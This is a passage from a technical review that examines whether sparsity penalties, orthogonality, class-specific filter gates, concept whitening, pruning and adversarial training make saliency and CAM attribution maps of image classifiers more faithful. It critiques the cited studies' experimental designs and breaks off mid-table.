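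A problem in the run with decorrelated batch normalisation is a likelier explanation for the ablation results than a real interaction between the two parts. If their effects simply added up, the combination would reach about 80%, so the interaction would have to be worth more than 15 points and turn two harmful changes into a benefit. Huang and colleagues also report that their method consistently improves the accuracy of residual networks (the family that includes ResNet-18) on this same dataset. Training settings chosen for the other networks may not have suited it. Even a successful run might not have shown what SaliencyDecor's whitening does without masking, because decorrelated batch normalisation can replace normalisation layers throughout a network, while SaliencyDecor whitens a single representation.

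Other recent studies that score an orthogonality penalty on photographs with a pointing game or a deletion curve are hard to find, and researchers who saw no effect may not have published it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) instead describes networks trained on adversarially altered images with a Gaussian filter added to their intermediate layers. The filter blurs each channel, which makes neighbouring positions more correlated. The maps nonetheless stayed sparse and became more stable, with no loss of faithfulness on ROAD, a deletion-type test. Correlation between neighbouring positions therefore doesn't seem to ruin a map, but this result is not evidence about correlation between channels.

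### Filters that belong to one class

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses sparsity in a different place, through a method called class-specific gates. A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel. In an ordinary network, most filters in the last convolutional layer respond to several classes. Liang and colleagues wanted each filter to respond to only one or a few classes.

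They introduce a matrix G with a row for each of the C classes and a column for each of the K filters. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and the largest entry in every column must be 1, so that every filter belongs to at least one class. During some of the training epochs, an image with label y has its channels multiplied by row y of the matrix, which blocks the filters that belong to other classes. Training minimises

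$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G\rVert_1, g)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, ŷ is the ordinary prediction and $\hat y^G$ the gated one. The last term is an L1 penalty that applies only when the entries of G add up to more than a limit g.

Optimising everything at once worked poorly because the gates block most channels and so weaken the gradient through the gated path. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between training with the gates and training the network normally. On CIFAR-10, they use the gates and update G in one epoch out of three. The gates are absent at test time because choosing a row of G requires the label.

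Using the label also weakens the gated loss. If every filter responded equally to every image, and each class's score were the sum of its own filters, the gates would leave only the horse filters on for a horse image. The prediction would be perfect even though no filter had detected a horse. The ordinary epochs prevent this because all classes would tie without the gates.

The filters did become more class-specific. Liang and colleagues measured the mutual information between each filter's activation and its best-matching class, and on CIFAR-10 the average over filters rose from 0.112 to 0.160. The maximum with ten equally common classes is 0.325, so the average rose from 34% to 49% of the maximum. On two networks with fixed gates, the correlation between the weights of filters for different classes roughly halved. Filters for the same class remained highly correlated, so a CAM map for one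 class can still add up many similar channels.

The accuracy cost depends on the number of classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Filters | Standard | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| Six animals from PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

The two gains, 23 images out of 10,000 and 12 out of 1,700, are within sampling error. The loss of 1.9 points on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, is too large to be sampling error. Liang and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable or slightly better overall, which does not reflect this loss. A shortage of filters may explain it. On ImageNet the entries of G averaged 0.0016 and summed to about 820, so the average class had the equivalent of 0.8 of a filter, compared with 6.4 on CIFAR-10.

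### Do class-specific filters improve CAM?

To test localisation, Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on the six animals and compared their maps with outlines of the animals. They kept the region with the top 30% of CAM values and computed its intersection over union (IoU) with the outline, meaning the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Gates improved localisation for almost all classes. These are the average IoU scores for cats:

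| Map | Standard | With gates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, all channels | 0.368 | 0.403 | +0.035 |
| One channel's activation | 0.382 | 0.467 | +0.085 |
| Input gradient of one channel | 0.257 | 0.288 | +0.031 |

The share of cat images in which the CAM region had an IoU of at least 30% rose from 78% to 84%. The largest gain was for maps of a single channel's activation, which fits the theory that a penalty helps most where a map depends on the choice of channels. TopRep also shows a single channel, but it gained nothing from the penalties on molecules. One difference is that a gate ties each channel to a class, while the Gini penalty only makes the readout weights unequal.

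The test was easy because Liang and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, leaving little background to highlight by mistake. If the animal fills 60% of the crop and the CAM region covers 30% of the pixels, a randomly placed region would have an IoU of about 0.25, and one entirely inside the animal would have 0.5. The scores of 0.368 and 0.403 both fall in the middle of this narrow range. The gain may be real, but the crops can't show whether the network has stopped using grass or fences, which is the main concern with a photograph classifier.

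More seriously, the two networks differed in more than their gates. Both started from weights trained on ImageNet, but training froze the first two of the four main blocks of layers in the standard network and the first three in the gated one. The gated epochs also used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the 0.00001 used in the ordinary epochs. Freezing more layers preserves more of the features learned from ImageNet's far larger collection, and these features may localise animals better with or without gates. Training a standard network with the same frozen layers and learning rates would show whether the gates caused the improvement.

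Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing faithfulness, though for channels rather than pixels. After they removed the filters that the gate matrix assigned to "plane", the gated CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. The standard network still could after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to planes. The gate matrix had therefore identified filters that the network used to recognise planes. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard network, because a filter can respond strongly to planes but have a small readout weight. A fairer test would have removed the standard network's filters that contributed most to the "plane" score.

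The method does not favour features of the animal over shortcuts. A filter that responds only to the watermark on horse photographs is perfectly class-specific, while a filter for legs is needed for horses, cows and sheep. The gates may therefore push the network towards a shortcut when it appears in only one class and the real evidence is shared between classes.

### Axes with names

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced concept whitening, the method that Proietti and colleagues adapted to molecules. It rotates whitened channels to match named concepts, such as "airplane" or "bed", each defined by a set of example images.

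Let ψ(z) be the whitened representation of an image, and let $q_1, \dots, q_k$ be the directions that will become the first k channels. The method chooses them to maximise the average activation of each concept's examples along its own direction,

$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} q_j^\top \psi\big(z_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $z_i^{(j)}$ is the representation of the i-th example of concept j, and all directions must have length one and be orthogonal to one another. Training alternates between the ordinary classification task, with the rotation fixed, and an update of the rotation every 20 batches, with the rest of the network fixed.

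Requiring axes to be orthogonal can keep them from fitting the concepts well. If the average directions for "airplane" and "sky" are 40 degrees apart, two axes at right angles can't match both, and the best compromise leaves each axis 25 degrees off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that occur together, and suggest allowing correlated channels within a broader topic.

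Concept whitening had little effect on accuracy when it replaced one batch normalisation layer in each of four networks already trained to recognise scenes. After one more epoch of training, accuracy had changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points, from starting values of about 54%. This is another reason to doubt that whitening alone must lower accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues then measured how well the representation separates concepts, using the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts relative to the similarity within each concept. This ratio was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Adding a loss that trained the standard network to classify the concepts lowered it only to 0.85. But rotation doesn't change cosine similarities, and the concept examples influence training only through the rotation. The improvement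 therefore comes almost entirely from whitening, including its subtraction of the mean, and is weak evidence of whether the axes match their names.

The researchers also tested whether each axis matches the concept it is named after. They ranked test images by their activation on the axis and computed the AUC for picking out images of that concept. The axes generally scored higher than both the best single filter of a standard network and directions fitted to a standard network after training. A high AUC shows that the "airplane" axis responds to airplanes, but other axes may also carry information about airplanes.

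To test whether the classifier uses an axis, they also shuffled that axis's values among the test images and measured how much the loss increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis considerably worsened the recognition of airfields and had almost no effect on bedrooms. This is direct evidence of what the network relies on, and it is easier to interpret than the same test on correlated channels, where one channel can partly substitute for another.

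None of these measurements tests an attribution map, and Chen and colleagues, who criticise such maps as unreliable, didn't set out to improve them. The rotation need not change a CAM map. It does change a map of a single axis, but that map shows where the axis is active, and even a correctly named axis can respond to something other than the named object. When the researchers put concept whitening in the second layer, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis generally had a white or grey object on a blue background. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis. A faithful map of the "airplane" axis would have to show this response to colour rather than to an aircraft.

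In a case study on skin lesions, one concept was that the patient was under 20. An axis can match that concept well and matter to the diagnosis, but age has no location in the image, so annotators couldn't outline a correct region. A localisation score for this axis would therefore be meaningless. A faithful map would mark whichever skin features the network uses to estimate age, but the axis's name doesn't identify them.

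## Sparse activations, penalised weights and pruning

The Gini penalty limits how many channels the readout uses, but each of those channels can still be active across a whole photograph or molecule. Penalising the activations themselves is closer to the original hypothesis. A position where every channel is zero gets a CAM score of zero, whatever the readout weights are, so sparser activations can directly produce a sparser map.

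### Two ways to make activations sparse

The simplest method is to apply the L1 penalty to the activations, so that an entry stays nonzero only if it reduces the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty. As with BRO, a network can lower the penalty simply by shrinking its activations and enlarging its readout weights to match, so researchers also need to limit the weights or normalise the activations.

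Top-k gating closes this loophole by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Its effect on a map depends on which activations are compared. If the k largest are chosen from the channels at each position separately, a patch of empty sky can keep as many active channels as a bird, and the map may not become any more concentrated. Clearing the background requires comparing activations across positions.

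Gating can also mislead gradient-based attribution. Suppose four channels have values 0.9, 0.5, 0.49 and 0.1, and the gate keeps the k = 2 largest. The third channel gets a gradient of zero, although raising its value by 0.02 would make it replace the second channel and might change the prediction.

Top-k gating can cost almost no accuracy. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer whose hidden layers have 3,072 units, and kept only 128 of them active for each image patch. These are the results on ImageNet:

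| Test | Ordinary network | Top-128 network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

(Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right.)

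A limit of 128 active units does little harm partly because the ordinary network is already sparse. On average, only 6.3% of hidden units are active in such a transformer, or about 190 of 3,072, so the limit is a modest change. Li and colleagues also found that sparsity emerges when the training labels are entirely random, with fewer than 10% of units active in every layer, so sparse activations do not show that a network has found the right evidence. They also do not give the readout a sparse representation in this design, because another weight matrix mixes each hidden layer's active units back into a dense vector.

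### Few tests of the maps themselves

It is hard to find experiments that score attribution maps from image networks trained with an L1 activation penalty or top-k gating, so there is very little evidence for or against the most direct form of the sparsity hypothesis.

A related experiment uses lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. *ConwayNet* (2026) measures how strongly a convolutional network's gradient maps favour the object, using a log-ratio that is positive when they do. After training, the log-ratio was 1.13 with inhibition and 0.47 without it, but an untrained network without inhibition already scored 1.09. Inhibition seems to have preserved and slightly sharpened a preference for the object that ordinary training weakened. Because an untrained network can score this high, the score is weak evidence of what a network has learned to use, so the main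 causal evidence in *ConwayNet* comes from a separate test that doesn't use gradients. In a fully connected network, the maps also favoured the object, but they reflected a sensitivity built into the inhibition rather than what the network relied on.

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared nine attribution methods on time series such as sensor readings, and included dropout, L1 and L2 regularisation among the training conditions. They conclude that the choice of regulariser affects the quality of the attribution maps. Their six quality measures, which include faithfulness and localisation, were nearly uncorrelated, so a regulariser that improves one may not improve the others. One version of their faithfulness test replaces the highest-ranked time points individually, while the other replaces a whole stretch around the peak, which favours methods that mark connected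 stretches. A penalty that produces isolated peaks could look better or worse depending on the version used.

### Sparse units are no easier for people to interpret

Another argument for sparse activations is that a unit that rarely fires should respond to something specific, which people should find easier to identify. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that weakly activate it, then asked which of two new images activates the unit more. Participants averaged about 80% correct when the examples were natural images, compared with 50% for guessing. The study covered 767 units from nine networks, with 30 participants per unit.

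The researchers measured sparseness in two ways, as the share of positions where a unit is inactive and as the share of images in which it is inactive everywhere. Neither measure was meaningfully related to how well people understood the unit. This is fairly good evidence against a strong effect, but it can't rule out a weak one, because with 84 units per network a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to be significant within a single network.

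The result has limited bearing on sparsity penalties. These networks were trained without one, so the comparison is between units that happened to be more or less sparse, whereas a penalty might change what the units respond to. Also, a unit that nobody can interpret can still contribute to a faithful attribution map, since the map only has to show where the evidence is.

### Weights that suit a decision tree

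Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) combined sparsity with orthogonality in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*. Their penalty acts on the weight matrix $W_l$ of every layer:

$$\Omega = \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l\rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^\top W_l - I\rVert_1$$

They wanted to explain a network by training a small decision tree to imitate it. A tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. A unit with a single nonzero weight has the same kind of boundary. The orthogonality term stops many units from using the same feature and pulls each weight vector towards length one. Among vectors of length one, those with a single nonzero entry have the smallest L1 norm, so the orthogonality and L1 terms together favour units that use a single feature.

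Because the input features are fixed, a harmless rotation in the first layer can't satisfy this penalty, as it could a penalty on inner channels. But a layer can't have more mutually orthogonal units than it has inputs. The method did poorly on an artificial dataset with two features when the first layer had 100 units.

Schaaf and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network make the same prediction. For each penalty, they picked the smallest tree that matched the predictive performance of the unpenalised network, and then averaged over five splits of the data:

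| Dataset | No penalty | L1 only | L1-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Titanic survival | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Mushrooms | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Adult income | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding orthogonality to L1 gave a gain of 0 to 0.03 over L1 alone, about as much as results varied between splits. Its clearer benefit was that it often produced much smaller trees at the same accuracy.

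Fidelity measures how well a tree's predictions match the network's, whereas the faithfulness of an attribution map concerns the reasons behind the network's predictions. If a network recognises seabirds by their beaks and a tree recognises them by the water, the two agree on every photograph that shows both beak and water. Fidelity also rises when the network becomes simpler. A tree with no tests can perfectly imitate a network that gives every input the same answer. One of the mushroom trees came close to this, with a single test on odour.

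In several cases, the trees also became less consistent as the penalty grew stronger. On the Titanic data, the trees from ten networks with different initial weights all agreed on every test passenger under a weak penalty, but on only 70% of passengers under the strongest. Fidelity rose from 0.91 to 0.98, so each tree still described its own network well, but the networks differed more from one another. This fits the theoretical result that sparsity forces a choice between similar features, which chance can decide.

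### How much pruning removes

Pruning deletes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Researchers can also use it to test whether a sparser network is easier to explain, although it doesn't penalise the representation.

Early studies of pruning were encouraging. Frankle and Bau (2019) found that a heavily pruned ResNet-50 kept most of the concepts that people can recognise in its channels, as Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*. Weber and colleagues (2023) saw less noise in Grad-CAM maps after moderate pruning of VGG-16, another image network, and worse maps after heavy pruning, though they didn't measure this rigorously. More worryingly, Tan (2024) found a case where removing the least important neurons without retraining left the predictions unchanged but made the explanations collapse.

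The most common method is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. A short calculation suggests why its effects depend so much on severity. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, these are the shares of the total squared weight that disappear:

| Weights deleted | Magnitude pruning | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 7% | 50% |
| 70% | 22% | 70% |
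| 95% | 72% | 95% |

Deleting the smallest 20% of weights barely changes the network, while deleting the smallest 95% destroys most of its function unless further training restores it. Random pruning does serious harm even when it removes few weights.

### Moderate pruning of a photograph classifier

Suwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then deleted the smallest weights across all layers, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the network again, repeating the cycle to reach higher sparsity. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours to keep the image fairly realistic. They summarised each curve by the area over it, where a larger area means a steeper fall and counts as better.

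| Weights deleted | Accuracy | Faithfulness, plain gradients | Faithfulness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.15% | baseline | baseline |
| 10% | 83.08% | better | about the same |
| 20% | 84.31% | best | about the same |
| 30% | 85.58% | better | gains begin beyond this level |
| 50% | 84.99% | better | among the largest gains |
| 70% | 83.99% | better | among the largest gains |

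Accuracy varies by a point or two with no trend, so pruning reduces it little, if at all, here. The improvement in the maps depends on the attribution method. The researchers' summary that light-to-moderate pruning makes the maps more faithful holds for plain gradients but not for integrated gradients, whose maps improved most at the heaviest pruning levels.

Both kinds of map looked sharper at 10 to 30% pruning, but integrated gradients scored best for faithfulness from 50% on, where background noise had returned. A faithful map should look messy if the network relies on the background, and there is some evidence, from one class judged by eye, that the heavily pruned network did. The researchers used a method called CRAFT to extract the recurring visual patterns that most affected the "parachute" score. In the unpruned network, these were mainly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30%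 pruning on, they were increasingly mixed with water and unrelated textures, and by 70% most of them had little to do with parachutes.

The curves may also be steeper only because the pruned networks are more fragile. Removing random pixels from the same images would measure this fragility, and subtracting the resulting curve would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

### Traffic signs: a gain on one dataset of two

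Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Smaller is Better*, with VGG-16 networks that classify American signs (the LISA dataset) and German ones (GTSRB). They pruned only 10 to 20% of the weights, before or after training, and included an adversarially trained network for comparison. On the American signs, where the unpruned network reached 97.6%, accuracy fell in every case:

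| What they pruned | Before training | After training, then retrained | After training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights in each layer (19%) | 94.5% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Smallest weights overall (20%) | 93.9% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Whole filters or channels (10%) | 91.3% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

Pruning did not make the maps sparser, although the researchers had expected it to. Pruning after training changed the maps' Gini index by at most 0.01, and pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25. The researchers still judged the maps clearer by eye.

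They also expected pruning to reduce noise by shrinking the gradients, but pruning can make them larger. Suppose an input reaches the output through two connections with weights 1 and −0.9, so the gradient is 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the −0.9 connection first, which raises the gradient to 1.

On ROAD, accuracy on the American signs fell faster for nearly all the pruned networks than for the unpruned one, which the researchers count as a gain in faithfulness. On the German signs, the curves for plain gradients from pruned and unpruned networks overlapped, and results for the other attribution methods were similar. Only the American signs therefore show a gain over ordinary training, although the researchers describe the two datasets as consistent. Pruning also reduced accuracy throughout on the American signs. On the German signs, most networks with individual weights removed reached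 99.5% accuracy or more, and those with whole filters or channels removed reached between 94.4% and 98.1%.

Such curves are hard to interpret, as a ResNet trained on the American signs shows. Removing the highest-ranked pixels hardly reduced the unpruned network's accuracy, and Suwal and colleagues took this to mean that its maps were unfaithful. Another explanation is that the network can recognise a sign from any of several parts. If it needs only the shape or the symbol, a map that ranks the symbol first is correct even though deleting the symbol leaves accuracy unchanged. Pruning could remove the network's ability to use one of these parts, which would make the curve steeper and the classifier worse.

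### Collapse at 95% in medical images

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pushed pruning much further. For *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, they trained two types of network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and removed up to 95% of the weights with four methods:

- **Magnitude pruning** deletes the smallest weights. (The paper calls it "L1", but it involves no L1 penalty.)
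- **SNIP** keeps the weights with the largest product of weight and loss gradient, an estimate of how much the loss would change without them.
- **GraSP** uses second derivatives to keep the weights that best preserve the flow of gradients during training.
- **Random pruning** is the control.

The study measured the faithfulness of Grad-CAM maps by masking the highlighted regions in 20 steps and averaging the relative fall in the predicted probability. With SNIP and GraSP, this score stayed fairly stable up to 95% sparsity. With magnitude pruning, it held up at low and moderate sparsity and then fell sharply. With random pruning, it soon approached zero.

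Accuracy followed a similar pattern for magnitude and random pruning, but not for SNIP and GraSP. SNIP networks lost accuracy gradually, while GraSP networks lost some immediately and then declined slowly. The faithfulness of the maps barely changed for either method. Accuracy generally fell earlier for rare diseases than for common ones, but the maps did not deteriorate in any consistent order across diseases.

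To explain the collapse, the researchers examined the layer that Grad-CAM uses. These are the shares of values near zero for ResNet-50 on the X-rays, at 95% sparsity:

| Network | Gradients near zero | Activations near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% |

Removing nearly all the small weights made the activations far less sparse, so evidence about pruning can't replace the missing tests of activation penalties.

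Khalid and colleagues conclude that the maps fail because the gradients collapse, but there may be a simpler cause. If Grad-CAM is applied to the last layer before pooling, as it usually is, each gradient in a ResNet-50 is a readout weight divided by 49, the number of positions. The gradient column would then only give the share of readout weights that are small. This fits the reported figure for random pruning, 96.5%. Deleting 95% of the readout weights at random, when 29.2% of the remainder are already small, should leave 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.292 = 96.5% near zero.

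On this interpretation, magnitude pruning deleted almost the whole readout. The network would then give every image the same scores, and every possible map would have a faithfulness score of zero, because masking an image would not change the network's output. The collapse would show that the network had stopped working, not that sparsity makes a working network hard to explain. Pruning everything except the readout would test this interpretation.

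The GraSP networks come closest in this study to the sparse readouts that Henderson and colleagues wanted. About three quarters of the GraSP networks' readout weights would be near zero, compared with 29% in the unpruned network, but their Grad-CAM maps were about as faithful as the unpruned network's.

The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison between methods is uneven, because they trained the SNIP and GraSP networks after pruning but not the magnitude-pruned or randomly pruned ones. The advantage of the gradient-based methods may therefore come partly or wholly from that training. The ImageNette results make this plausible, since magnitude pruning followed by retraining kept 84% accuracy with 70% of the weights removed, and integrated gradients scored better than before.

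## Sparse attribution maps from adversarial training and attribution penalties

The original hypothesis has two steps: a sparse representation should produce a sparse map, and a sparse map should be more faithful. Adversarial training and attribution penalties test the second step separately, because they make the map sparse without requiring a sparse representation. Adversarial training was designed to make a network resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input, and sparser maps are a side effect.

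### How an attack becomes a penalty

At each training step, a search procedure plays the role of an attacker. It looks for the change δ to the input that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

The maximum norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by up to ε.

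Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out the result for a linear classifier with weights w and labels y of −1 or +1. Its ordinary loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$ for some increasing function g. The best attack moves every input by ε in the most harmful direction, which gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L = g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

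The L1 norm of the weights appears in the loss without an explicit penalty. With weights (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the correct class's score by 0.45.

Chalasani and colleagues also show which weights shrink. They define a feature's strength as its average product with the label, after centring. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight has the right sign, each training step increases the weight, on average, by at most an amount proportional to the feature's strength minus ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight therefore shrinks on average for a feature of strength 0.02 but can grow for one of strength 0.3.

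Adversarial training can also remove suppressor variables. In the earlier two-input example, the best ordinary classifier has weights (1, −0.8), but the second weight makes it easier to attack. At ε = 0.5, accuracy under attack is 57% with the suppressor and 69% without it, and the best robust linear classifier gives the suppressor zero weight. Its map marks only the informative input and is perfectly faithful, but its accuracy on unaltered data is 11 points lower than the ordinary classifier's.

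In one-layer models, sparse weights produce sparse attribution maps. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for these models, integrated gradients gives each input a share of the change in output proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline. An input with zero weight therefore gets zero attribution, so an L1 weight penalty should make the maps sparse as well as adversarial training does.

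### An L1 weight penalty falls behind in deep networks

The experiments confirm this for logistic regression but not for deep networks. Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index of the absolute attributions. These are the average gains over ordinary training for integrated gradients, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy loss |
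|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (logistic regression) | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (logistic regression) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased sparsity nearly four times as much as the L1 penalty and lost less accuracy. On the other two image datasets, it lost more accuracy than the L1 penalty. Comparing the methods at a single setting each was inconclusive, so the researchers varied the strength of both on four of the datasets. At comparable accuracy, adversarial training gave sparser maps, with the largest advantage on images. Results were similar on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks.

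The weight penalty fails perhaps because sparse layers can combine to make the output depend on many inputs. If every unit keeps only ten incoming weights, a unit three layers up can still depend on 1,000 inputs, more than the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Adversarial training instead acts on the output's overall response to each pixel, regardless of how many layers lie between them.

### From the maximum norm to an L1 penalty on gradients

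For a small enough attack, a deep network's loss is nearly linear around the image. The attacker again moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss, which adds about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$ to it. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like an L1 penalty on the input gradient.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, developed this idea into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective is

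$$\hat R_n(f) + \varepsilon_n\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f) + \lambda_n R_{\mathrm{WD}}$$

The first term is the average loss over n examples, and the last is weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. The middle term measures how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction within the budget, divided by ε. The wrong direction is up for an example with label 0 and down for one with label 1.

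When the loss is absolute error and outputs lie between 0 and 1, this objective is adversarial training without the weight decay. An example with label 0 has loss f(x), which the attacker raises to the highest value f takes within the allowed perturbations. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the objective closely resembles adversarial training but is not identical to it.

As ε shrinks, the middle term approaches the average size of the gradient. The attack determines how to measure that size: a limit on the maximum norm leads to the L1 norm, and a limit on the L2 norm leads to the L2 norm. The theorem states that, as the data and the hidden layer grow, the trained networks have a subsequence that converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit minimises

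$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x))\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common it is. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large a network's weights must be to represent f, and α is the limit of λ/ε.

For a linear function $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the gradient is w everywhere and the Barron semi-norm is $\lVert w\rVert_2$. The whole expression reduces to

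$$\lVert w\rVert_1 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_2$$

This resembles the elastic net, a standard regression penalty that adds an L1 norm and a squared L2 norm.

Suppose two inputs carry the same signal but the second is half as strong, so any weights with $w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 1$ fit the data. Minimizing the L2 norm alone gives (0.8, 0.4). Minimizing the combined expression gives (1, 0) for every α up to 1, and (0.89, 0.22) at α = 2. If the inputs are equally strong, the L1 norm is the same however the weight is split between them, and the L2 norm is smallest when the split is even.

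As with the seabird classifier, the penalty favours the stronger signal, whether or not it is the intended evidence.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The loss can change only at a limited rate as the output changes, and constant outputs must do clearly worse than the best function.
- Each class has a continuous density on a bounded domain, and the two densities together are positive everywhere in it.
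- Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest expected loss.
- The budget ε shrinks slowly enough that $\log^{3/2}(n)/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ and $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$ approach zero, where m is the number of hidden units. Weight decay shrinks at the same rate as ε. One valid choice is m = n and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$.
- Training finds a minimum of the objective, or comes close enough to one.

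Under these conditions, the L1 term can make little difference in the limit. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the output, so when the data cover the whole domain, at most one function minimizes the expected loss. By the theorem, training then converges to that function regardless of its gradients.

More than one function can minimize absolute error, but only in unusual data. The best output is 1 where one class is more likely and 0 where the other is. A function with a finite Barron semi-norm can't jump between these values, so there has to be a region between the two areas where both classes are exactly equally likely.

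The theorem therefore only partly explains the sparse maps seen in practice. With the fixed budget and finite data of real training, the L1 term can change the function even if this raises expected loss. The simple linear approximation of the attack may explain more about these maps than the limit does.

### Sparsity depends on the shape of the attack

Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients, which is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. The sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with their own objective.

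The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but these maps are not sparse in any ordinary sense. Gaussian noise in an image of this size would score about 0.21. On ImageNet, the researchers also found that very few gradient entries were exactly zero, though most were extremely close to it.

For deeper networks, they counted the gradient entries below various thresholds. This count is harder to interpret because adversarial training also shrinks gradients overall, which can raise the count without changing the map's pattern. Hoyer sparsity ignores overall scale, and on CIFAR-10 it also rose with the budget. Small budgets increased sparsity and kept accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

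Their most informative control replaced the maximum-norm attack with one limited in the L2 norm, and Hoyer sparsity did not increase. On two-dimensional toy data, maximum-norm training produced class boundaries parallel to the axes, so the gradient mostly pointed along a single input. L2 training produced roughly diagonal boundaries. Training against attacks is therefore not enough to make gradients sparse. The sparsity comes from the norm the experimenter uses to limit the attack, which is unrelated to where the evidence lies.

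### Sparser maps and a doubtful loss of stability

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* provides more measurements of the maps themselves, comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a Gaussian filter after the first block of layers. Lower is better for relative output stability (ROS), and higher is better for sparsity (Gini) and faithfulness (the deletion test ROAD).

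| Dataset and map | Gini, ordinary → adversarial | ROAD, ordinary → adversarial | ROS, ordinary / adversarial / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
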